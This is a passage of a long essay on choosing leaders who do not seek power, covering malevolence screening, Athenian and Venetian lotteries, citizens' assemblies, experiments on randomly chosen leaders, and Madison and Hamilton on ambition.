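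Faking matters less to an employer than these figures suggest. In earlier research, faking didn't make personality tests worse at predicting how well applicants would do. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, take this as a sign that faking well requires intelligence. An applicant clever enough to work out how the ideal salesperson would answer may also be good at selling. But the same cleverness makes someone who abuses power more dangerous, so a test that clever abusers can pass misses the people it is most important to catch.

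Althaus and Baumann consider asking former colleagues, who know more about a candidate than an interviewer can learn in an hour. But a manipulative candidate may have charmed them, or may bribe them. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at the sight of someone in pain. Researchers would first need to scan known examples. The obvious ones are diagnosed psychopaths, but they may differ from psychopaths who have escaped diagnosis.

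*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, a later essay, proposes screening politicians, civil servants and the staff of AI companies, and argues that even an imperfect test is probably better than none. A commenter who had done doctoral research on the problem replied that tests that are harder to fake are also much less accurate, so the fakeable ones often predict an individual's behavior better. The commenter thought a better test might require something as invasive as collecting everything a person had written online. Even that might not work, since *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025) compared people's self-reports of such traits with their activity on Reddit and found no reliable pattern in their language or in how toxic their comments were.

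An imperfect test is better than none if it excludes a larger share of abusers than of harmless people. Suppose the town of 1,000 tests everyone and then holds a lottery among those who pass. If 80% of abusers and 20% of harmless people fail, the risk of picking an abuser falls from 5% to 1.3%, even though 190 of the 230 people who fail are harmless. But if abusers learn to fake their answers and only 10% of them fail, while 20% of harmless people still do, the risk rises to 5.6%. The test is then worse than a lottery among everyone, as the exclusion rule is when every abuser hides.

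Dangerous people may also pass because they sincerely believe they are good. *What is malevolence?*, a survey of research on malevolent traits, points out that these traits are compatible with real moral convictions. A narcissist may think that nobody else can save the world and that opponents deserve whatever they get. Such a person could see taking power as a sacrifice and would feel no need to fake reluctance.

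Covert tests avoid the problem of self-knowledge because they measure what people do. Another commenter on *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* gives the example of police forces that secretly test their officers' integrity. An officer might find a wallet full of cash without knowing whether a colleague had planted it. The test works only if the officer can't recognize it, which is also a problem when testing AI systems. Covert testing is also expensive, and a planted wallet can't reproduce the temptations of running a country.

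Althaus and Baumann compare such measures to security clearance, for which officials already put up with intrusive questions about their friends, finances and medical history. They also warn that a government could use a test for malevolence to brand its opponents as psychopaths. The more the public trusted the test, the more damage a false result would do, and the more an ambitious person would want to control it.

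## How have institutions kept power from those who seek it?

Institutions have seldom tried to measure how much anyone wants power. Muhammad turned away people who asked to govern, and the citizens of More's imaginary Utopia do much the same. Athens and Venice instead let ambitious people take part but used lotteries to make their efforts count for less. Other institutions compel people to serve, whether they want the post or dread it.

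### Athens

In the fourth century BC, Athenians filled nearly all their civilian offices by lot. Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, counts 500 council members, a few hundred other officials (from market inspectors to prison wardens) and 6,000 jurors a year, out of at least 30,000 male citizens. The main exceptions were the generals and some treasurers, whom the citizens elected.

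The Greeks don't seem to have started drawing lots because they distrusted ambition. Malkin and Blok (2024) show in *Greeks Drawing Lots* that for three centuries before democracy, Greeks drew lots to divide inheritances, plundered goats and the meat from sacrifices. Because a lot is impersonal, a man who got a poor share had nobody to resent. Demont adds that lotteries suited aristocrats too. According to one ancient account, Athenians in the early sixth century BC drew their nine archons, then the chief magistrates, by lot from forty men chosen beforehand. A lottery like that shares power only among a few leading families.

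By the fourth century, Athenians were also using lots to prevent cheating, as the elaborate procedure for choosing jurors shows. *The Constitution of Athens*, a work attributed to Aristotle, describes it:

1. Each man who wanted to serve that day handed in a ticket with his name on it.
2. An attendant hung the tickets in rows of five. The attendant was himself drawn by lot, so that the same man couldn't tamper with the tickets every time.
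3. An archon drew black and white dice, one for each row. A white die meant that all five men in the row would serve. If 50 men turned up for 25 places, there would be ten rows, five white dice and five black ones.
4. Each chosen juror drew a counter that assigned him to a court, and received a staff in that court's color so that he couldn't slip into a different one.
5. A further draw decided which magistrate would preside in which court.

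Nobody could know in advance who would hear a case, so it was hard to bribe the right jurors or pack a court with friends. Demont describes the stone machines that held the tickets. Scholars understood these machines only after the archaeologist Sterling Dow worked out what the rows of slots were for.

The Athenian lottery for public office needed protection from corruption. Athens had once let its local districts fill some offices by lot, and the districts sold them. The city then moved most of these draws to its ten tribes, which were larger and presumably harder to bribe.

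A man chosen by lot to be archon could take office only after answering questions before the council and again before a court. The examiners asked who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tombs stood, whether he treated his parents well, whether he paid his taxes and whether he had served on military campaigns. They did not ask whether he wanted the office or would be good at it. They then invited accusations, and voted even if nobody made one, so a dishonest man who had bought off his accusers could still be rejected.

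Auditors checked the accounts of everyone who had held office, and a jury could make an embezzler repay ten times what he had taken. A man could hold most civilian offices only once in his life and sit on the council only twice, so the lottery was no use to anyone who wanted a long career in power.

These rules didn't remove the advantage of coming forward. Demont thinks the draw included only men who wanted to be in it, not all Athenians. Aristotle's account reports a complaint that after Pericles introduced pay for jurors, the volunteers were always common people rather than men of better position. The complaint is snobbish, but it shows that who volunteered depended on what the job offered.

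A lottery among volunteers stops ruthless people from winning by fighting harder, but it doesn't change who volunteers. Athens had some protection because a small group of power-seekers couldn't have filled its council, even if all of them had volunteered. The council had 500 seats a year and each man could serve for at most two years, so it needed at least 250 new men a year on average, or 7,500 over thirty years.

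Athens compelled one large group of officials to serve. Men in their sixtieth year had to arbitrate private lawsuits, and a lottery decided which cases each man took. Anyone who refused lost his civil rights, unless he was abroad or held another office that year. People could therefore infer only an arbitrator's age from his appointment.

The lottery kept ambitious Athenians from collecting offices, but they could still seek power in other ways. They could stand for election as general, an office with no term limit, or lead the people through speeches, which required no office. Aristotle complains about Cleon, who shouted and used coarse abuse on the speaker's platform, and about Cleophon, who introduced a payment of two obols for theatergoers and then lost his influence to a rival who promised three.

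### Venice

Venice had a single ruler, the doge, who held office for life, so drawing one citizen at random would have been much riskier than in Athens. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the Venetians chose each doge by a mix of lotteries and votes. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) analyzes the procedure, which started with the members of the Great Council aged 30 or over. In 1268 there were 480 of them, all from the city's ruling families.

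| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lottery | 30 men | – |
| 2 | Lottery | 9 | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lottery | 12 | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lottery | 9 | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lottery | 11 | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

The 9 men left after the second round chose 40 others, a lottery cut the 40 to 12, the 12 chose 25, and so on. No two members of a family could sit in the same group. Voters could approve as many names as they liked, and in every group except the last, a name needed approval from at least three quarters of the members.

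In *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, Molinari (2020) thinks the Venetians wanted to stop a family or clique from installing its own man and gaining permanent control. They also shut the voters away to make fraud and bribery harder. A briber couldn't know which 41 men would make the final choice until the ninth round was over.

Mowbray and Gollmann calculated a faction's chances of winning if the council were split into two sides, each loyal to one candidate. The result depends almost entirely on the 9 men who vote in the third round. A faction with at least 7 of the 9 is certain to win, because it can fill the later groups with its own members. A faction with 2 or fewer is certain to lose, because the other side then has at least 7. With 3, 4, 5 or 6 members, its chances of winning are about 20%, 39%, 61% and 80%. The table below combines these figures with the odds of getting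 each number of members to give a faction's overall chances, assuming a large council. It compares them with the chances under an ordinary majority vote and under a lottery in which everyone writes down a name and one randomly drawn slip decides the result.

| Faction's share of the council | Majority vote | One random slip | Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 12% |
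| 40% | 0% | 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 88% |

Venice's procedure for electing a doge made it harder to be certain of winning. A candidate with the support of 60% of the council would be sure to win a majority vote, but in Venice he would still lose one time in three, so he had reason to gather more support. Mowbray and Gollmann found that if a doge shared a fixed reward among his supporters, each supporter's expected share was largest when the faction made up about three quarters of the council. A minority also had some bargaining power. Once it had 138 of the 480 members, the third round would more likely than not leave both sides short of the 7 votes they needed, and they would have to negotiate.

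The drawback of this protection is that the Venetian procedure gives a candidate with 40% support a one-in-three chance of winning, when he would have none under a majority vote. The procedure is also less useful than a majority vote against a briber who would be satisfied with a modest chance of winning.

The boy who drew the lots was the weak point in Venice's system for electing its doge. From 1328, an official went to pray at St Mark's Basilica on election day and picked the first boy he saw afterwards. Everyone knew when and where this would happen, so a faction could in principle train a boy to cheat and make sure the official saw him first. Before 1328, one of the nobles drew the lots himself, which was presumably even easier to rig.

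Venice's election procedure did not keep out men who wanted to be doge. Francesco Foscari was an underdog in 1423, and in the final group's ninth ballot he had only 17 of the 41 votes. He won with 26 in the tenth. People claimed that his supporters had been voting for a man nobody wanted, so that others would turn to Foscari as the alternative, and had then suddenly switched to Foscari themselves. He stayed in office for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

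The procedure also did little to spread power beyond the leading families. The 75 doges elected under it had only 44 surnames, and 70 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. Before 1268, the office had passed from father to son six times. That did stop, but probably because of an earlier reform. In the mid-eleventh century Venice stopped doges from appointing a co-ruler, who had in effect been the next doge, and from then until 1268 no doge came from his predecessor's family.

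Venice may have done as much to discourage seekers by making the office less attractive. The doge had to pay some of the state's expenses himself, and strict laws limited what he could do and kept him from profiting from the post. One historian whom Mowbray and Gollmann cite says that voters also preferred older men, because this reduced the risk of giving someone power for life. Doges served for about 7 years on average after 1268, compared with 11 before.

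Some nobles may have worried about being elected against their wishes. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that the best plan for such a man was to build as large a faction as he could, get its members into the final group of electors, and have them vote for somebody else. An ambitious man would do the same until the last vote, so an observer looking for signs of eagerness in the first nine rounds could not have told the two apart.

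### Choosing clergy by lot

Venice alternated between votes and lotteries, while some churches hold one vote and then one lottery. When an Old Order Amish congregation in North America needs a new minister, each member whispers the name of a suitable married man to a leader. Every man with enough nominations, usually two or three, goes into the draw. The leaders hide a slip of paper in one of several identical hymnbooks, and each man picks a book. The man who finds the slip becomes an unpaid minister for life.

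Amish men promise at baptism to serve as ministers if the lot falls on them, and members regard wanting the post as a sign of pride. A man can't nominate himself, and he would gain little from campaigning, because where three nominations are enough, a man with three has the same chance as a man with thirty. But this also means that three loyal friends can put a bad candidate into the draw. His chance of being chosen then depends on how many others are nominated, falling from one in two with a single rival to one in eight with seven.

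The Coptic Orthodox Church of Egypt makes the final choice of its pope by lottery. In 2012, clergy and lay electors voted on five candidates, and the top three entered the lottery. A blindfolded boy then drew the name of Bishop Tawadros, who had come second in the vote.

The Coptic pope is drawn by lot from the three candidates with the most votes, so a candidate has a reason to court electors only until he is sure of a place in the top three. Further votes don't improve his one-in-three chance. If he would have been certain to win an ordinary election, the draw cuts the value of his campaign by two thirds. The Coptic and Amish churches treat unwilling candidates differently. A reluctant Coptic bishop could ask his supporters not to vote for him, whereas an Amish man has already promised to serve.

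### Juries and citizens' assemblies

Jury service is the most familiar modern way of compelling people to hold power. Courts summon people at random from lists such as the electoral register, and can fine those who ignore the summons. Nobody can apply, so someone eager to convict is no more likely to be summoned than anyone else. A jury isn't a perfect sample of the public, because judges excuse some people and lawyers may object to others. Jurors lose their power when the case ends.

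Citizens' assemblies look similar but depend on volunteers. An assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually a few dozen to a couple of hundred, who meet to study a policy question and make recommendations. Organizers invite a large random sample of the public, then choose the members by a second lottery among those who accept. Even choosing whom to invite can be difficult. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), the organizers of a German assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 towns and cities while giving every resident in the country an equal chance of getting one.

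Six committees of the British parliament commissioned Climate Assembly UK to consider how the country should stop adding to greenhouse gases by 2050. Climate Assembly UK reports that 30,000 invitation letters went out from November 2019, with a fifth reserved for the poorest areas, where fewer people reply. Anyone aged 16 or over in a household that got a letter could accept, except for members of parliament and their staff, local councillors, elected mayors and paid employees of political parties. The rule excluded people who already worked in politics but not those who hoped to.

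The assembly's official report says that 1,748 people accepted, or 5.8% of the number of letters. Since an average household has about two eligible people, only about 3% of those who could have accepted did so. A computer drew 110 members from the pool, and 108 turned up. They received £150 per weekend, plus travel, food, accommodation and, if needed, help with childcare.

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to accept the invitation. The volunteers differed even more from the population in their attitudes. Only 4 people in the whole pool said they were not at all concerned about climate change, too few to fill the 6 or 7 seats that would have been their proportional share of the assembly. Such people were more than twenty times rarer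 among the volunteers than in the population.

Organizers correct for this with quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members from each group. Climate Assembly UK used seven characteristics, including age, education, region and concern about climate change. Of its 108 members, 3 were not at all concerned and 16 were not very concerned, together a slightly larger share than in the population.

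Quotas based on attitudes rely on people to describe themselves honestly. There were about 3 places for the 4 volunteers who were not at all concerned about climate change, while the average volunteer had a 6% chance of a place. An activist who knew this could have claimed to be unconcerned and become the fifth person competing for those places, with a chance of about 60%. Nobody has shown that anyone did this, but asking candidates how much they want power has the same problem.

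### Making the volunteers' chances more equal

Quotas force organizers to give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If a pool has many graduates and few people who left school early, the early leavers must have a better chance. Older computer programs made the inequality much worse than necessary because they picked people one at a time to avoid breaking a quota later, without accounting for each volunteer's overall chance of selection.

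Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, designed a program that controls these chances directly. Suppose an assembly of two must have one man and one woman, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. Eight people volunteer:

- one woman with a degree
- one man without a degree
- three women without degrees
- three men with degrees

The woman with a degree can serve only with the man who has none, so those two make one possible pair. The other six people can make nine pairs. If the organizers chose one of the ten pairs at random, the first two people would each have a 10% chance of serving, and the others would each have a 30% chance. If they instead chose the first pair a quarter of the time and each of the other nine a twelfth of the time, everyone would have a 25% chance.

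Real assemblies are too large for anyone to list every possible combination of volunteers. The program, called LEXIMIN, starts with a few combinations that satisfy the quotas, and sets the odds on them to give the volunteer least likely to be chosen the best chance. It then looks for another combination that would improve the result, adds it and recalculates, until no further combination helps. If several solutions are equally good for the least likely volunteer, it picks the one that is best for the second least likely, and so on. Finally, it draws one combination using these odds.

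Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older program on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. For example, 321 people volunteered for 30 places at one assembly, so the average chance was 9.3%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 4.7%. By June 2021, one British organization had used LEXIMIN to select the members of more than 40 assemblies.

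The method can also make the draw easier to check. For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers turned the program's results into a numbered list of 1,000 possible assemblies, then chose one in public by drawing three digits with lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared in 47 of the possible assemblies could see that they had a 4.7% chance of being selected. Athenians had similarly hung their tickets in a stone frame and drawn dice in front of everyone.

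But LEXIMIN equalizes chances only among people who volunteer, and typically only 2% to 5% of the people invited do so. The earlier paper by Flanigan and colleagues tried to equalize everyone's chances from the start. Let *q* be the probability that a person accepts an invitation. Their chance of serving is then

chance of an invitation × *q* × chance of selection from the pool

If a volunteer's chance of selection from the pool is inversely proportional to their probability of accepting an invitation, everybody starts with the same chance of being selected. For example, if 8% of one group and 2% of another accept invitations, a volunteer from the second group should be four times as likely to be selected as one from the first.

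This closely resembles the formula for the literal inverse principle, with willingness to serve in place of desire for power, but the extra weight is meant only to offset low rates of volunteering in some groups. The researchers estimated *q* from characteristics such as age, education and region by comparing the climate assembly's volunteers with people in a general survey, so they didn't have to ask people how keen they were. In a simulation based on these estimates, everyone's chance was nearly equal, whereas an older program gave some people less than half an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance.

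The correction works only for the characteristics in the data. A bossy retired teacher and a shy one of the same age, sex and region get the same estimated *q*, although the bossy one may be much more likely to accept. If so, the pool will have too many bossy retired teachers, and the formula can't correct for that. It also can't correct for the absence of people who would never accept.

### How volunteering undoes the lottery

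*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post about LEXIMIN on the blog Equality by Lot, is skeptical of the whole approach because the volunteers are usually so unrepresentative. It says that quotas only "supposedly compensate" for this. The earlier example of an imaginary town shows how serious the problem could be if people were invited to hold an office that attracts those who would abuse it.

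Suppose the town invites 200 of its 1,000 people at random. On average, 10 of the 200 are abusers. If people accept at the same rates as they put themselves forward, 40% for abusers and 4% for everyone else, the pool contains 4 abusers and about 8 others. A random draw from this pool picks an abuser 34% of the time, the same as a random draw from those who put themselves forward.

Random invitations do make it impossible for a particular seeker to plan on getting a seat, since most people never receive a letter. But they don't change the kind of person who says yes. The town can reduce the risk by persuading more of the harmless people to accept:

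| Harmless people who accept | Abusers in the pool | Others in the pool | Risk of picking an abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 8 | 34% |
| 10% | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| 20% | 4 | 38 | 10% |
| 40% | 4 | 76 | 5% |

The risk falls to that of a full lottery once harmless people are as willing to accept as abusers are. Compulsory service has the same effect, because the pool then includes all 200 people, 10 of whom are abusers. Paying people and providing childcare is a milder way to get more harmless people to accept, and it lowers the risk provided that the money doesn't attract more abusers too. The risk in a real assembly is probably far lower than these figures, because someone who accepts an invitation by letter may be curious or flattered, and needn't have the drive it takes to run for office.

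Members can also leave after the draw, which allows further self-selection. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Organizers often keep substitutes, and Climate Assembly UK also chose five extra members, partly from groups that were more likely to drop out. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing the original members so that the assembly is likely to stay balanced if some of them leave. These methods protect the quotas but not the mix of motives, because they make up for a missing young man with another young man who was willing to come.

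Climate Assembly UK could only make recommendations, so someone who loved giving orders would have had little reason to give up six weekends for it. An assembly that could pass laws would tempt such people more, which would strengthen the case for making service compulsory, as Athens did for its arbitrators. But serving would take much more of people's time than a jury trial usually does.

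## How well do reluctant and randomly chosen leaders perform?

Lotteries and compulsory service put people in charge who would never have applied. Experiments conflict on whether these people lead well, mostly because the leaders' tasks differed greatly between experiments.

### Lost in the desert

The result most favorable to random leaders comes from Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998), in *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*. They asked small groups of Australian students to imagine being stranded in the wild, for example after a minibus had overturned in the desert, and to rank items by their usefulness for survival. Roberto (2011), in *How You Select the Leader Matters*, lists the four arrangements they compared. Some groups had no leader, some chose one by discussion, and some were led by the member who scored highest on a self-rated leadership questionnaire. The rest had a "random"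 leader, who was the first person in alphabetical order according to *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*.

In the first experiment, with 188 students, groups with random leaders made better decisions than groups with selected leaders. In the second, with 167 students, they also did better than groups with no leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision when they later ranked the items alone. Martin (2003) reports that members of the random-leader groups nevertheless thought their groups were less effective, and that nobody predicted the result when Haslam and colleagues described the experiment to other people.

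Haslam and colleagues suggest that selected leaders assert their superiority and so weaken the group's sense of unity. This could explain why groups with random leaders did better than groups with selected ones, but not why they did better than groups with no leader. There may also be a simpler explanation. The questionnaire picked people with a high opinion of their own leadership, who had no reason to know more about deserts than anyone else. If they thought their score entitled them to overrule the others, they would have replaced the group's pooled knowledge with their own guesses.

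Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown*, found much the same with 119 women at a Delhi college. Each group ranked 15 items and was scored on its error, from 0 (perfect agreement with experts) to 112. Groups with random leaders averaged 82, groups without leaders 86 and groups led by the top scorer 87. All three averages are worse than the error of about 75 expected from ordering the items at random. The analysis also counted each woman separately, although everyone in a group shared one score. There were only seven groups per arrangement, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

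Ahuja and colleagues also cite a 1965 experiment by Goldman and Fraas, in which leaders chosen for their ability at the task did best. Random selection may therefore work better than a bad method of choosing leaders but worse than choosing them for this ability.

### Does winning go to leaders' heads?

Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris*, tested whether competitive selection makes leaders worse. They put 864 students in Zurich into groups of six, had everyone answer 30 general-knowledge questions, and gave each group's leader money to divide. In a third of the groups the top scorer became leader, in another third a lottery picked any of the six, and in the rest a lottery picked one of the top three. In 1718 the University of Basel adopted a method similar to this last one to stop powerful families from controlling the appointment of professors.

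The leader then chose one of four ways to pay the group, in units worth about 11 cents:

| Leader gets | Each follower gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| 270 | 130 | 920 |
| 370 | 10 | 420 |

A leader who chose the last option gained about $18 compared with equal shares and destroyed two thirds of the group's money. Berger and colleagues counted the last two options as abuse of power. They expected it mainly from overconfident leaders, meaning those who thought they had answered more questions correctly than they really had. They give the numbers for these leaders, and their overall rates of abuse imply the rest:

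| | Top scorer leads | Draw from top three | Draw from all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident leaders who abused power | 11 of 28 | 3 of 25 | 6 of 17 |
| Other leaders who abused power | 4 of 20 | 10 of 23 | 8 of 31 |
| All leaders who abused power | 15 of 48 | 13 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Leader's extra correct answers, compared with followers | about 7 | about 3.5 | about 2 |

The method of selection made no significant difference overall. Berger and colleagues emphasize the top row and conclude that combining a contest with a lottery reduces hubris, but the other leaders showed the opposite pattern, and nobody has explained why. With candidates like these students, an organization that used the lottery would gain almost nothing in honesty and would get a less knowledgeable leader.

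It might gain more if most of its candidates were overconfident, as candidates for chief executive may well be. If four in five were overconfident, and the candidates behaved as these students did, choosing at random from the top three would cut the rate of abuse from 35% to 18%. The experiment doesn't show whether contests attract overconfident people, because the students took the quiz before they knew it could make anyone a leader, and so weren't seeking the post.

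### When volunteers do better

Other experiments favor people who step forward. Rivas and Sutter (2011), in *The benefits of voluntary leadership in experimental public goods games*, found that groups contributed more to a common fund when their leaders had volunteered. The details are in an earlier version, Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*. Each member of a group of four received 25 units per round and could keep them or put some into the fund. Someone who contributed *c* units, when the group contributed *C* in all, earned

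25 − *c* + 0.4*C*

Each unit contributed therefore costs the giver 0.6 and earns each of the others 0.4. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each person earns more by contributing nothing while the others contribute.

Rivas and Sutter let any member of some groups volunteer to contribute first, and the others could see the amount. They gave other groups the same schedule of leaders that a volunteer group had produced, so the only difference was whether the leader had chosen to go first. They also tried randomly chosen leaders who kept the role throughout and could either reward one member after each round or exclude one from the next.

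| Type of leader | Average contribution (out of 25) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Imposed, leading only by example | 8.7 |
| Volunteer, leading only by example | 15.7 |
| Random, able to reward a member | 14.2 |
| Random, able to exclude a member | 20.8 |

Volunteers clearly did better than people who had to go first. *To lead or not to lead* reports the same for a similar game. But volunteering here meant risking one's own money with no power over anyone, so it was more like making the first donation at a charity dinner than running for president. Randomly chosen leaders did well when they had power. Groups whose random leader could exclude people contributed the most, and after 16 rounds 8 of these 14 groups voted unanimously to keep their leader.

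Volunteering also mattered less when leading didn't require generosity. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) had 108 people play a game in which everyone's earnings depended on the lowest number that anyone in the group chose. Choosing a high number made sense only if the others did too, and otherwise wasted money. Players therefore needed to trust each other, but groups performed about equally well whether or not their leader had volunteered.

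Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2014), in *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, used a similar game to compare random leaders with elected ones. Groups of five students played employees who each chose how many of 40 hours to work hard, and the laziest member's hours determined everyone's bonus. Most groups soon sank to zero. Some then got a leader, who could do nothing except send messages. In the last six rounds, the laziest member's average hours were as follows:

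| | No leader | Random leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bonus as before | 0 | 19.8 | 25.5 |
| Higher bonus | 5.2 | 30.3 | 38.7 |

Randomly chosen leaders achieved about three quarters of the improvement that elected ones did. Voters had favored people with good quiz scores and a record of hard work, but neither quality made a leader more effective. Followers also responded no differently to the same message when it came from an elected leader. Elected leaders did better because they sent useful messages more often, and being elected seems to have made them try harder.

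These differences make sense given what each group needed. In the desert exercise, the members had to pool what they knew, and the leader's main task was not to hinder them. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) similarly found that groups setting interest rates in an experiment did no better with a designated leader than without one. The common fund needed someone to make the first sacrifice, and the lazy firm needed someone to keep urging everyone on. A head of government has to do all of these things. Random selection looks safest for choosing someone to chair a discussion, and riskiest for choosing someone who must inspire people without being able to reward or punish them.

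### A hermit and a general

None of these experiments deliberately put reluctant people in charge, and none lasted long enough for anyone to tire of ruling. History has better examples of reluctant leaders, but they are individual cases.

By July 1294 the cardinals had failed for more than two years to agree on a pope. Peter of Morrone, a hermit in his late seventies or eighties, warned them that God would punish the delay, and they responded by electing him as Celestine V. He was holy and had founded a religious order, but he didn't know how to manage the papal court. King Charles II of Naples brought him to live in Naples and strongly influenced his choice of cardinals. Officials took advantage of him, and he sometimes granted the same church post to more than one person. In December he confirmed that a pope could resign, and then resigned. His successor, Boniface VIII, feared that opponents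 would rally around Celestine and kept him locked up until he died in 1296.

George Washington is the usual example on the other side. In December 1783, after commanding the American army through the War of Independence, he handed his commission back to Congress and went home to his farm, though he could probably have kept a great deal of power. When he became president in 1789, he wrote that he felt like "a culprit who is going to the place of his execution". He left office after two terms.

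These cases prove little. Washington had eight years' experience of high command, while Celestine had spent decades living in caves, so the difference in how they performed could be due to preparation and have nothing to do with reluctance. Celestine's failure also doesn't show that ambitious leaders do better. Boniface, an able lawyer who liked power much more, quarrelled with the king of France until the king's men took him prisoner. Washington and Celestine both gave up power peacefully, and this may be the best reason to want leaders like them, since it protects against tyranny, though not against incompetence.

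### Effort, skill and advisers

The experiments partly support the objection that unwilling leaders work less. Elected leaders in the lazy firm sent more useful messages than randomly chosen leaders did. In Rivas and Sutter's game, volunteers contributed roughly 18 units when they led, and imposed leaders roughly 12. Imposed leaders still gave more than their followers, so they didn't simply shirk. Pay and public attention might narrow the gap, but a leader who hates the job will probably work less than one who loves it.

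A lottery also selects less skilled leaders than a contest. In the Zurich quiz, leaders drawn from the top three had about half of the top scorer's advantage over the followers, and leaders drawn from all six had less. Berger and colleagues argue with a mathematical model that a well-designed mixture of contest and lottery always beats a contest alone, because it avoids provoking abuse. But this depends on the assumption that contests provoke abuse, and they found no overall difference in their own experiment. Without that effect, the mixture sacrifices skill for no benefit. A shortlist still makes sense where its candidates are nearly equal, since choosing among them at random then sacrifices little skill.

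The worry that staff and lobbyists will rule in place of a reluctant leader fits Celestine well. He disliked the work, so others did it, and they had their own plans. Ambitious rulers need advisers too, but they usually care enough about their power to notice when somebody is taking it. A reluctant ruler needs some other reason to pay attention, such as a strong sense of duty, and one who is merely indifferent has no such reason.

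### The threat of losing office

People who don't want to keep office have no reason to fear losing it. Suppose a selfish official values another term at *V*, and taking a bribe raises the chance of losing that term by *q*. The official will refuse any bribe smaller than

*q* × *V*

If another term is worth $100,000 and the extra risk of dismissal is 30%, the threat deters bribes below $30,000. If the official doesn't care about staying, *V* is zero and the threat doesn't deter any bribes. For Celestine, *V* was negative because he would have preferred to be dismissed.

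*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses audits of local governments in Brazil to compare mayors who could run again with mayors in their final term. Those who could run again misappropriated 27% less money, which suggests that the threat of losing an election matters. The final-term mayors weren't reluctant leaders, but they were equally free from that threat.

Other penalties can replace the loss of re-election. If the official must pay a fine *F* whenever the bribe would lose them the next term, the threshold becomes *q* × (*V* + *F*), and a fine of $100,000 deters the indifferent official exactly as much as re-election deterred the other. Athens did something similar with its audits and tenfold repayments. But courts can fine officials only for wrongdoing they can prove, while voters can also dismiss them for being lazy or foolish.

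The objection applies fully to people who care about neither power nor results, and to anyone serving a single term by lot. It doesn't apply to everyone the inverse principle favors. The measles campaigner, for example, would hate to lose office with half the children unvaccinated.

### Is it fair to make people rule?

Forcing people to govern may wrong them even if they govern well. Celestine gave up the life he had chosen, then lost his freedom because he resigned. Supporters of compulsion can reply that everyone benefits from government and so owes a share of the work, as with jury service. This is convincing for a duty that is short, paid and equally likely to fall on anyone, but much less so for a post that takes years or puts the holder in danger, because even if a fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of being picked, the person picked bears the whole burden.

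Letting people refuse solves this problem but brings back self-selection. Generous pay, a guaranteed return to one's old job and exemptions for hardship are reasonable compromises. Compelling someone to serve as a single ruler with great power seems a poor idea on practical grounds too, since a resentful ruler could do a lot of damage.

### Putting ambition to work

The main alternative to keeping ambitious people out of power is to have them check each other. James Madison explained how in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of essays defending the proposed American constitution, where he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He wanted to divide power between branches of government and give each one the means to resist the others, such as the president's veto. Officials would have a personal motive to use those means, because an attack on the powers of their office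 would threaten their own power.

Under Madison's plan, reluctance can be a defect. Legislators who don't care about power may not bother to resist a president who is taking it, so a legislature full of them could be more dangerous than one full of rivals. The plan is also weak when ambitious people cooperate. Members of a legislature may gain more by helping a president from their own party than by defending the legislature. The plan also needs several centers of power strong enough to check each other, and it includes no remedy once one of them has won.

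Alexander Hamilton went further in *Federalist 72* (1788), arguing against limits on how often a president could be re-elected. He called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds" and thought it would lead a president to undertake long and difficult projects for the public good, but that a president who had to leave before finishing them might never start. He added that a greedy president who knew he had to leave would take what he could before his term ended. Brazilian mayors who had to leave office behaved in roughly this way two centuries later.

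Fame is a private reward, so Hamilton was recommending a motive that the inverse principle distrusts. Washington fits Hamilton's theory about as well as he fits the inverse principle. He cared intensely about his reputation, and giving up command of the army made him famous across Europe. But the love of fame encourages leaders to give up power only where the public admires them for it, and it produces wars where the public admires conquerors.

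### The case for governing by lottery

Modern advocates of lotteries mostly avoid the problem of the single reluctant ruler by proposing large assemblies. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero described one such system in *Against Elections* (2014). Each assembly would have 300 randomly chosen members and deal with one subject, such as agriculture or health. Members would serve for three years, with a third of them replaced every year. They would hear from experts, then consult the public, then write and vote on laws. The pay would be high, and people who were selected could decline to serve.

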